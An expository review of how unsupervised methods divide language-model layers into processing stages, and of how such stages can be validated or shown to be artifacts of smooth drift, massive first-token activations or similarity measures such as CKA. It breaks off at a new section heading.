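# Validating processing stages found by unsupervised methods in language models

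## What a processing stage is and how unsupervised methods look for one

A processing stage is a contiguous stretch of a computation that researchers treat as one kind of work. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide language models into stages. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, hypothesised four stages in which the model joins word fragments into whole entities, builds features of the context, converts those features into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction by removing features that only add noise. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, counted three phases in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with the first and last each taking about a fifth of the network's depth. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure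 in Large Language Models*, also counted three, but in the four Qwen models they studied, the boundaries fell on average at 11% and 51% of depth.

These groups measured different things, so some disagreement is expected. It is harder to tell which boundaries reflect real structure in the network. Many of the methods that find them are unsupervised, meaning they divide up the network's internal activations without labels showing where one stage ends and the next begins. Such a method will usually return stages even from a network that has none, so any stage it finds needs a separate test to check that it is real.

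### The layer trajectory

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, the list has 768 entries, and it passes through a stack of 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer $\ell$

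$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The values of $h$ after each layer, taken in order, form the layer trajectory. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) write it as $\tau = (h^{(0)}, h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(L)})$, where $h^{(0)}$ is the vector before any layer has acted and $L$ is the number of layers. They average over the tokens of a prompt, so each prompt gives one path. Since every layer only adds an increment, neighbouring points on the path tend to lie so close together that in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the whole path as a nearly continuous flow. Claiming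 that a model has stages means claiming that the character of the steps changes somewhere along this path.

### Layers, sentences and checkpoints

The layer trajectory belongs to a single forward pass, which is one run through the stack. A model makes hundreds of forward passes to write a paragraph, each with the text so far as its input. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formally separates propagation through depth from the step-by-step recursion that generates text. Each layer has its own weights and acts once per forward pass, but generation applies the same weights at every step, so the model can leave a state and return to it. Researchers who look for stages in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, typically take one activation vector per sentence and look for these recurring states,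 or regimes.

Learning itself may also pass through stages, which researchers can look for by comparing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. These stages are distinct from the layers, although both seem to run from simple to complex, so a variable that the network learns late need not sit in a late layer. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) distinguishes the two by training a separate linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a chosen variable off the residual stream, for every layer at every training step. This produces a grid of results by depth and training time.

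### Four ways to cut a sequence

The simplest method measures how much the residual stream changes between adjacent layers and marks a boundary where the change is large. Pandey and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they turn apart:

$$\text{SIM}(\ell) = \frac{h^{(\ell)} \cdot h^{(\ell+1)}}{\lVert h^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert h^{(\ell+1)} \rVert}.$$

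The reported values for GPT-2 are 0.35–0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70–0.85 in the middle half and 0.60–0.70 in the last quarter. The boundaries are at $L/4$ and $3L/4$ in all three models, and such round fractions do not look like the output of a detection rule.

Zhang and colleagues used a detection rule that combined three signals of change between adjacent layers. The first was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The other two tracked what linguistic probes can read and where attention goes. A peak in the combined curve counted as a boundary if it stood out by more than 0.3 and was at least three layers from the next. All eight models had exactly two peaks. Zhang and colleagues then resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the search. In seven of the eight models, the 95% interval for each boundary was at least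 17 layers wide. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the boundaries were at layers 10 and 23, and each interval was 22 layers wide. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to diffuse transitions. They may be right, but then the layer numbers are not very informative, and the rule for accepting peaks could partly explain why every model had two.

A fuller method compares every pair of layers. The similarities form a square table, where entry $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of layers $i$ and $j$, and a stage appears as a block of high values on the diagonal. *StructLens* (2026) reports such blocks, which it calls islands, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. *DOCS* (2025) compares layers by their weights instead, and finds two clusters in each of four models and more than two in Llama-3.1-70B.

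An algorithm can find the blocks instead of a person picking them out by eye. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses one on image models. The analyst chooses a number of blocks, $k$. The algorithm scores each candidate block by the average similarity inside it, then finds the best way to divide layers 1 to $j$ into $t$ blocks, using its solutions for shorter stretches and $t-1$ blocks. When it reaches the last layer with $t = k$, it traces its choices backwards to recover the boundaries. This gives the best possible division for the chosen $k$, but doesn't show whether $k$ was the right number.

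Change-point segmentation comes from the statistics of time series. It looks for breakpoints $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} C\left(y_{\tau_k+1:\tau_{k+1}}\right) + \text{penalty}(K),$$

where $C$ measures how badly a simple description, such as a constant level, fits the data between two breakpoints. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) states the problem in this form and applies it to training checkpoints. The penalty has to be there because an extra cut never makes the fit worse.

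Lombardo and colleagues use a related method. They measure how closely the directions most useful for predicting the next token agree between adjacent layers. Plotted against depth, this agreement rises, flattens and then falls. They split the curve at its midpoint, draw a straight line between the ends of each half, and place a boundary where the curve is farthest from each line. The rule can only give two boundaries, one per half. To support it, they show that single-humped curves fit the data well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.75 and mostly above 0.9, but a hump that bends gradually, with no corner, would pass the same check.

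The hidden Markov model (HMM) is the most elaborate of the four. It assumes that at every step the system occupies one of $M$ states that nobody can observe directly, and that the observed data depend on the current state. Its parameters are a probability for each starting state, a transition matrix and an emission distribution. Entry $\pi_{ij}$ of the transition matrix is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ at the next step. The emission distribution, often a Gaussian, gives the data that each state tends to produce. For a state sequence $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and data $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the model's joint probability is

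$$p(s, z) = p(s_1)\,p(z_1 \mid s_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\,p(z_t \mid s_t).$$

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present one. The chance of leaving a given state is therefore the same at every step, however long the stay has lasted, so the time spent in the state follows a geometric distribution. Users tend to overlook this consequence.

Analysts fit the parameters with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the states from the current parameters and the parameters from the estimated states. They then decode the data, using the fitted model to compute how probable each state is at each step. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) shows the result for nine neurons recorded in the taste cortex of a rat. It assigns a moment to a state only when that state's probability exceeds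 0.8, so some moments stay unassigned. In machine learning, *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fits HMMs to sequences of checkpoints, each described by 14 summary measures of the weights. The number of states is an input here too, and analysts usually fit models with different numbers of states and compare them on data held out from fitting, or by a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter.

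### One boundary for every input, or one for each

Pandey et al. and Zhang et al. both average over tokens before they look for a boundary, and they report boundaries for a model as a whole. Lad et al. caution that stages of this sort have fuzzy edges, that more than one can run at once, and that they are aggregate patterns which particular kinds of token will not follow.

Averaging over tokens can hide sudden changes in how individual tokens are processed. Suppose every token switches abruptly from one kind of processing to another, each at its own layer. The average at layer $\ell$ then tracks the share of tokens that have switched by that layer, so it changes gradually if the switching layers vary widely. A sharp break in the average requires either that most tokens switch together or that a few tokens with very large values dominate it.

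Some analyses avoid this by computing a boundary for each token. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top-ranked prediction stays the same as the deepest layer's, and plots the distribution of settling layers in six models. These boundaries still need to be tested, because every token has a settling layer by definition. If no earlier layer qualifies, the last one does, since it always agrees with itself. An HMM offers a compromise, using one set of states and transition probabilities for all inputs but decoding a separate sequence, with its own boundaries, for each input.

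### What happens when the trajectory only drifts

We can apply the methods above to a trajectory in which one feature of the residual stream grows by the same amount $d$ at each of $L$ layers, with a little noise added so that the steps are not exactly equal. Apart from the noise, no layer differs from any other.

A percentile threshold will always mark boundaries, since a quarter of any list of distinct numbers lies in its top quarter. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) counted a layer of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a reasoning "hop" when the change in activation size reached the 75th percentile of all such changes. The model has 28 layers and so 27 changes, of which the rule keeps seven on every problem. They report an average of 7.00 hops both when the model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning, and offer the match as one sign that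 the two modes are similar internally, but the rule would give seven hops in either mode.

Change-point segmentation can divide a steady drift into stages even though the drift has no boundaries. Fitting one constant level to the whole drift leaves a squared error of about $d^2L^3/12$. Cutting the drift into $k$ equal pieces, each with its own level, reduces the error to about $d^2L^3/(12k^2)$, so two pieces remove three quarters of the error and three remove eight ninths. The best cuts are evenly spaced, so a request for three stages yields an early, a middle and a late third, which is also what a reader is likely to expect of a real network.

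The same thing happens with real data. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions with no connection to model internals, searched for breaks in the monthly mix of topics. An algorithm that is told how many breaks to find returned dates for every number from one to five. A second algorithm returned exactly the same dates, but this agreement adds little because both minimised the same objective. A third, which adds a penalty for each break and may return none, found none at any penalty tried. The study concludes that the change was gradual but still uses the two-break solution for its main analysis.

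In a similarity matrix, the drift produces a bright band along the diagonal that fades evenly on both sides. A true block has corners, where similarity drops suddenly between neighbours. The block-finding algorithm returns $k$ blocks whether the matrix contains true blocks or only drift.

When data drift smoothly, an HMM places its states at successive points along the drift and decodes an orderly sequence from one to the next. Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025) demonstrated a related failure in *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems* by simulating a particle that fluctuates in a single smooth well. A two-state HMM showed clean switching between two states that do not exist, and using BIC to choose the number of states gave three. The BIC comparison included only state models, with no smooth model among them. Hu and colleagues found something similar in 40 training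 runs of an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 dataset. They describe the learning dynamics as smooth, yet their HMM represents every run as the same chain of states, with the size of the weights rising at each transition.

Two papers take precautions against mistaking steady drift for an abrupt change. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which looks for abrupt changes along a generated answer, fits each segment with a slope as well as a level, so that a steady trend counts as one segment. It then requires odds above nine to one in favor of at least one change point over none. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) subtracts a linear trend before it searches, and treats each boundary as a candidate until a different measurement shifts in the same place. Fitting slopes and subtracting a trend both account for linear drift, but a method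 that fits straight segments can still place false boundaries in a smooth curve.

### Three meanings of "the model has stages"

In its weakest sense, the claim that a model has processing stages is a convenient summary. It groups the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B to make them easier to describe, much as a map divides a continuous slope into bands of altitude. The grouping only has to be useful, whether the change between layers is gradual or abrupt.

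A stronger version is predictive. It holds that a description with stages forecasts new trajectories better than a description in which change is smooth, and so it needs a smooth rival to beat. Song and colleagues supply a candidate. They reduce each layer's activations to two coordinates, one for how distinguishable a document is from others and one for how many directions its tokens spread over, and model the movement from layer to layer as

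$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the position at layer $t$, $v_t$ the step that led there, $\alpha$ a measure of inertia, $\eta_t$ noise, and $F$ a force that depends on position but not on the layer number. One law covers all the depths Song and colleagues measured. In their eight trained models, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the force pulls trajectories towards a central region, which they enter at a median of 11% of depth and do not leave. A staged description's predictive claim fails if it cannot predict held-out trajectories better than a law of this kind. This test is limited because Song and colleagues exclude the embedding and the final layer, and Lad and colleagues place two of their four stages at the ends of the network.

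The strongest version of the claim is that the network does something different on the two sides of the boundary. Good prediction cannot establish this, because a model with too many states may fit better than one with the correct number. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) explains that this can happen when the assumed emission distribution is slightly wrong and extra states absorb the misfit. The extra states are acceptable for forecasting, but they are an error if the goal is to find out how many states the system really has.

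### Four questions for every case

Whether the number of stages is justified bears on the predictive claim. To test this, a study should compare the chosen number with more stages, with fewer, and with a smooth model that has no stages. An HMM with one state is not enough for the no-stage comparison.

One test is whether the stages vanish in a null model, a system built to lack the claimed structure and analysed in the same way. The usual choice is an untrained network with random weights. Song and colleagues built 156 of these, and in most of them the activations drifted with depth, either towards a state where the tokens of a document collapse together or towards noise, depending on the scale of the weights. Movement across layers therefore does not show learning. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports a more specific example from transformers trained on data generated by a known HMM,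 where the states inferred from activations could be checked against the truth. In the easy setting, an untrained transformer already showed nearly the same transitions between states. Random weights remove learning, and shuffling the layers removes their order. A smooth drift in a trained network depends on both, so it would vanish under either control, just as real stages would.

One test is whether the stages recur across seeds and models. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, and a stage that appears under only one seed may be an accident of that run or of the fitting procedure. Recurrence rules out such accidents but not gradual drift, because a method that cuts one smooth curve into thirds will do the same to every similar curve. All 40 of Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs followed the same path, and Schweiger and colleagues warn that the fictitious states in their simulations were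 reproducible.

Testing whether an intervention acts differently on the two sides of a boundary can support the strongest claim about it, provided the difference is specific to that boundary. Researchers can delete a layer, add noise to it, or copy in an activation from another run (activation patching), then observe how the output changes. If sensitivity changes gradually with depth, any two halves of the network will respond differently, and even a randomly placed boundary would pass the test. Zhang and colleagues compared their boundaries with random ones alongside their noise experiments, but they judged the comparison underpowered because it had only 20 random trials, and they left the causal role of their boundaries unconfirmed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) had more success on multiple-choice tasks. It sets the boundary at the first layer where the top-ranked tokens are all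 valid answers. This layer coincided with a change in the effect of patching in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. On a task whose only options were "positive" and "negative", "neutral" remained among that model's top-ranked tokens in the middle layers, so the definition placed the boundary too late.

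## Phases created by a few very large activations

Most measures of processing stages combine many inputs or tokens into one number per layer or pair of layers, and a few very large vectors can almost entirely determine that number. Researchers found this problem first in image classifiers and later in language models, and they have tested it more thoroughly in image classifiers.

### Block structure in image classifiers

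Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many depths and widths to classify images, then used linear CKA to compare every pair of layers within each network. A ResNet's layers add their outputs to a running sum, much as a transformer's do.

Suppose we run $m$ images through a network and record one layer's activations as a matrix $X$ with one row per image. The table $K = XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of rows, so $K_{ij}$ is large when images $i$ and $j$ produce large activations that point the same way. A second layer with activations $Y$ gives a table $L = YY^\top$ of the same size, even if the two layers have different numbers of neurons. Subtracting the row and column means from each table gives $K'$ and $L'$, and

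$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K'L')}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K'K')\,\operatorname{tr}(L'L')}}.$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and it doesn't change if we rotate a layer's activations or scale them all by the same factor.

In small networks, the CKA heatmaps showed only a fine checkerboard pattern. In deeper or wider networks, they showed a large bright square, or block, covering a long run of layers that looked nearly identical. Narrower networks developed the same block when Nguyen and colleagues cut the amount of training data, so the block depended on the size of the network relative to its data. They trained each design from 10 seeds. Every run of the deep and wide networks they plotted had a block, but its size and position varied between runs. Layers inside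 the blocks also had little similarity across seeds, whereas layers outside them matched fairly well.

A block that always appears but never contains the same thing is odd, and an equivalent way of writing CKA helps to explain it. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal component of a layer, meaning the $i$-th strongest pattern of variation across the images, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance it explains. Then

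$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so a strong component counts for far more than its share. Suppose two layers have the same first component, which explains half the variance in each, and the other half is spread evenly over 50 components that are completely unrelated between the layers. The numerator is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the denominator is $0.25 + 50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.255$, so the CKA is 0.98. The heatmap would show the layers as almost identical, even though half of the variance in each is unrelated to the other. If we removed the shared component, the CKA would fall to zero.

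Nguyen and colleagues found this in the networks with blocks. Within a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing that component almost eliminated the block.

### Dominant datapoints

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same researchers (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) later traced that first component to a group of images they called dominant datapoints. Most test images' activations had small values along the component, but those of the dominant datapoints had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one trained network, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in a second network that differed only in its seed, they had white ones. This explains why blocks from different seeds looked so different.

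Dominant images also produced activations with much larger norms (lengths) than other images, but only in the layers that formed the block. The background colour alone was enough to cause this. When Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the colour of its top left pixel, the plain blue image produced even larger activations in the first network than the photograph had, while a plain white one had much less effect. In the second network, white had the larger effect.

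They then recomputed the heatmaps without the dominant images, leaving the network unchanged. Dropping the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined, and in one run dropping 1% was enough.

Changing the kernel, the function that scores how similar two inputs are, also changed the picture. Linear CKA uses the dot product, which grows with the norms of both vectors. A cosine kernel divides the norms out, and a radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

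$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

depends on the distance between two vectors and never exceeds 1. In a small network, all three gave similar heatmaps. In the large networks the heatmaps differed, and the linear kernel produced especially strong blocks. Neither alternative was immune, however. Under the cosine kernel, the dominant images still formed a tight group that was unlike everything else, and under the RBF kernel they were far from all other images, including one another. Removing them eliminated the blocks under every kernel tested, so a switch of kernel is a weaker check than leaving out the extreme inputs.

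The blocks are not necessarily meaningless. In the 2020 experiments, simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations barely improved from one end of a block to the other, and pruning in the middle part of the network, where the block lay, reduced accuracy only slightly. Those measurements covered all the images, so the layers in a block seemed to contribute little to classification. A network can also work without a block. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20% of its variance, the blocks disappeared. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 94.5% on the CIFAR-10 dataset for a 164-layer network, and from 74.1% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100 for a 218-layer one. They caution that a training penalty may have other effects, so it is hard to say whether losing the block caused the gains.

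### The compressed middle of a language model

In a language model, the dominant vectors usually belong to the first token. Many models place a fixed marker at the start of every text. Within a few layers, the marker's residual stream often develops massive activations, which are values a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones. Many attention heads in the middle layers also direct much of their attention to this token, although it carries no meaning, and researchers call it an attention sink. The middle layers' activations also look compressed, as if the tokens' vectors had collapsed onto a few directions. This compression seemed separate from the massive activations and attention sinks.

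Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argued that the massive activation produces both the sink and the compression. They measured compression with matrix-based entropy. Stack the vectors of a text's $T$ tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$ give the strength of the matrix along $r$ perpendicular directions. Dividing each squared singular value by their total gives shares $p_j$ that sum to 1, and the entropy is

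$$H(X) = -\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy ranges from zero, when all the rows lie along one direction, to a maximum of $\log r$, when they spread evenly over all $r$ directions.

They computed this entropy for six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems, along with the norm of the first token and the share of attention heads that used it as a sink. At the same layers, the first token's norm jumped, entropy fell and the sinks appeared. From this they developed an account called Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention mixes information broadly across tokens. From 20% to 85% of depth, the massive activation compresses the representations and the sinks limit mixing. In the final 15%, the tokens' norms become more equal and attention narrows to specific positions, such as the previous token.

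The percentages are approximate. Mixing lasts for only the first layer in some models. The later boundary is gradual, since the other tokens' norms begin to rise at 40–60% of depth and slowly close the gap with the first token's. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently, because its first token's norm is large from the start and the other tokens' norms shrink.

### How one token sets the entropy

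A theorem in the same paper shows why a massive activation has to lower the entropy. Let $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ be the squared norm of the first token's vector, let $R$ be the sum of the squared norms of all the others, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between token $i$ and the first token. Define the alignment as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2 \theta_i,$$

which is 0 if every other token is perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The theorem states that

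$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R.$$

This holds because the largest squared singular value is the greatest total squared length that the rows can have along any single direction. Along the first token's direction, the first row contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so the largest squared singular value is at least $M + \alpha R$.

With $c = M/R$, the top direction's share of the total is therefore at least $p = (c + \alpha)/(c + 1)$. The entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r - 1$ directions, which gives the bound

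$$H(X) \leq -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1).$$

For example, if 101 tokens have mutually perpendicular vectors of norm 10, their entropy is $\log_2 101 = 6.66$ bits, the maximum for 101 tokens. Multiplying the first vector by 100 and leaving the others unchanged gives $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, $R = 10{,}000$, $c = 100$ and $\alpha = 0$, so $p = 100/101 \approx 0.990$. The three terms of the bound are then 0.014, 0.066 and 0.066 bits, for a total of 0.146 bits. The entropy equals the bound in this example, so changing one token's vector has reduced the entropy by 98%.

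If the other 100 tokens instead collapse onto a single direction, still perpendicular to the first token, the entropy is 0.080 bits. So when one token is this large, the entropy differs by 0.066 bits between the case where the other 100 tokens are fully spread out and the case where they have fully collapsed, compared with 6.64 bits if we left out the first token.

Real models come close to the example. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, the bound was loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle ones, where the largest squared singular value closely followed the first token's squared norm. The bound was tight even without its alignment term. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues take this as evidence that massive activations are the main influence on the middle layers' geometry. The tight bound also means that the measured entropy contains very little information about any token except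 the first.

Across models, changes in the first token's norm had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. The theorem guarantees this kind of relationship once the norm is massive, so the correlation is not an independent finding. The link between norm and sinks does not follow from the theorem, and it was weaker and more variable (0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.25).

Consistency across inputs is also less impressive than it looks. In each model, the phase began at the same layer for every input, and results on code, web text and harder mathematics closely matched those on the school problems. But a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token never receives information from the rest of the text. If every text opens with the same marker, its activations at each layer are identical across texts, so a boundary defined by them must fall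 at the same layer for every text.

### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the mechanism by intervening on it. The massive activation comes from a layer's feed-forward part (also called the MLP), so they deleted the MLP's update to the first token and kept everything else, including the attention update:

$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = x_0^{(\ell)} + \text{Attention}^{(\ell)}(x_0).$$

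In LLaMA3 8B, they needed to do this only at the first layer. The first token's norm, normally at least a hundred times larger than the other tokens' norms, then stayed within a factor of two of them. Entropy stayed at about 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. (They give these values in bits but label some of the entropy plots "normalized", so the figures may be fractions of the maximum.) The sink rate, normally 0.85–1.0 in this model, fell to zero throughout the network.

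Other models build up the activation in several steps. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to ablate layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B, and layers 0 and 5–7 in Pythia 410M, to eliminate the compression. Removing just one step reduced it only partly. In Pythia 410M they also capped the massive values at different levels. Lower caps raised the entropy and generally reduced the sinks, though the effect on sinks was less predictable. They acknowledge exceptions in which the compression disappeared but sinks remained.

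The collapse of the sinks is the more informative result of the ablation. Entropy was bound to recover once the first token's activations shrank, because the theorem had already linked the two. The sink rate, however, measures where the other tokens attend, so its collapse shows that, at least in LLaMA3 8B, a single update to one token changes how the attention heads behave at every later token.

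### Artifact or real phase

The compressed phase is an artifact if we take it to describe all the tokens. The entropy measurements don't show that the words of the text become compressed, and the worked example shows that the same valley can appear when the words don't change. The dominant images had the same effect in the ResNets, but there the analysts also removed them and examined what remained.

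Other evidence does support a real change in the middle layers. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to place its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. The first token's value vector, which a head copies when it attends to that token, is close to zero. A head that attends to the first token therefore adds almost nothing, and the other tokens exchange little information. On this reading, the massive activation helps reduce mixing between tokens, and a phase of limited mixing would affect every token.

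The best support for this reading comes from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who compared the texts with the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 web texts. The two groups differed in the middle and late layers, while the amount of mixing in the early layers hardly varied. Since the opening marker's vector cannot depend on the text, the variation must come from the tokens that follow it. Those tokens also gave the first token little attention until its massive activation had appeared.

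Even a sink rate of 1.0 would leave room for a good deal of mixing, because a head counts as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. They measure mixing directly with the entropy of each token's attention weights, which drops sharply after the first few layers in most models, from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4. But, as they point out, entropy would drop just as much if each token attended only to its neighbour.

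The model's performance at different depths only partly supports the proposed boundaries. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, inside the compressed phase. They also converted each layer's activations directly into answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy stayed flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply, in the middle of a single proposed phase. They did not place a boundary there because no massive activation appears or disappears at that point. This is consistent with their definition, but the definition therefore leaves out one of the clearest changes in what the model can do.

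### Measurements that would separate the two readings

The simplest check is to run the model on the same texts, drop the first token's row from each layer's matrix, and compute the entropy from the remaining rows. If the valley disappears, the compression was due to that token. If some of it remains, the other tokens are compressed too, and the size of the remaining valley measures how much. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report entropy only for the full set of tokens.

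Leaving out one token may not be enough, because some models have massive activations on several tokens. It would be safer to drop every token whose norm exceeds some multiple of the median and report how the result changes with the cutoff. Scaling every token to the same length is another option, but it may not remove the effect, since the dominant images in the ResNet results remained a distinct group under the cosine kernel.

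This check alone doesn't show whether the massive activation affects the other tokens. To test that, an analyst could compare only the other tokens' vectors in the normal model and with the activation removed. If the vectors follow the same path in both runs, the activation has little influence on them. If the paths separate starting at the layer where the activation normally appears, the activation does affect them. Attention weights are a poor guide to how much information moves between tokens, so it would also help to measure the size of the update each token receives from the others, excluding the first token's contribution. On the second reading, this update should be small in the middle layers of the normal model and grow when the massive activation is removed.

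Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report how the ablation affects norms, entropy and sinks, but not whether it makes the model worse at predicting text, which would also matter. A drop in performance would still be hard to interpret, because the rest of the network was trained with the massive activation present. Comparing models trained with and without a massive activation avoids that problem.

Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, provides a small-scale comparison of this kind, with models of about 450 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Some of the models use gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by learned values between 0 and 1, so a head can suppress its output without a sink. The first token received 25.8% of attention on average across layers in the standard model, compared with 0.9% in the gated model. Only the standard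 model had a clear compression valley. The gated model's predictions were slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 against 14.79 (lower is better).

At this scale, then, a language model can work at least as well without the compressed phase. The phase may still be useful in the standard model. Su suggests that gates take over filtering out irrelevant context and spread it across all the layers. If so, the sink is one solution to a problem that every model has to solve. Comparison with an untrained network can't show whether the phase is useful either. In the Pythia models, the massive activation, the valley and the sinks all emerged at around step 1,000 of training, so a network with random weights would lack the phase whether or not the phase is useful in trained models.

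Another comparison suggests that sinks and compression are partly separate. Su also trained a model that has no gates but adds information from the first layer to every later one. Its attention to the first token was only 2.1%, but it still had a valley, though a milder one. Su measured compression by counting the components needed to explain 99% of the variance, which is less sensitive to a single giant vector than matrix-based entropy is, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

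### CAST and the missing check

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported three phases of their own, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization. The paper appeared in October 2025, as did the one by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Fu, Liao and colleagues studied GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model on Wikipedia text, and they identified the phases from blocks in a CKA heatmap. They don't describe a rule for placing the boundaries or a comparison with two or four phases.

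Their main method estimates, for each layer, the matrix $T$ that best turns the layer's input into its output. It then counts how many of the matrix's singular values exceed a small fraction of the largest one, which they call the effective rank. In GPT-2, the effective rank fell from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then rose steadily through 419 at layer 6 and 540 at layer 8 to 756 at layer 11. The drop after layer 2 is the only abrupt boundary in these numbers. The later boundary, between compression and specialization, falls somewhere within the gradual rise.

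A massive activation could also cause an abrupt drop like this one. The cutoff depends on the largest singular value, so if a layer strongly amplifies one direction, the cutoff rises and fewer of the other directions count. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. When Fu and colleagues varied it, the count at layer 3 ranged from 64 to 507.

They do not report a check for this. Their paper does not mention the first token, attention sinks or massive activations, and gives no results with extreme tokens removed. They resampled their texts 20 times and found the low-rank layers every time, but each resampled text still has a first token, so resampling cannot detect the problem.

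Two features of their method make it less likely that the first token created the CKA blocks. They took activations after layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, and they used an RBF kernel, in which no pair of tokens can score above 1. First tokens also made up a small part of the data, between one row in 100 and one in 512. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that the RBF kernel was still sensitive to dominant images, and in one of their networks only 2 of the 128 images in a sample were dominant. Normalization also leaves the first token's unusual direction unchanged, and that direction is nearly the same in every text.

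Fu and colleagues came close to testing this when they repeated the effective-rank analysis using random features that approximate an RBF kernel. The rank stayed high in every layer, without the earlier drop in the middle layers. They interpret this as nonlinear structure that the linear method misses. Given the ResNet results, the drop may instead have come from a few extreme directions that the new kernel weighted less heavily. The rerun cannot show which explanation is right, because the rank it measures depends mostly on the number of random features chosen. With 50 features the average rank was 49.3, and with 10,000 it was about 4,725. Dropping the first token of each text and redrawing the original heatmap would be a much more direct test.

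## Random and shuffled networks as a test of three-phase accounts

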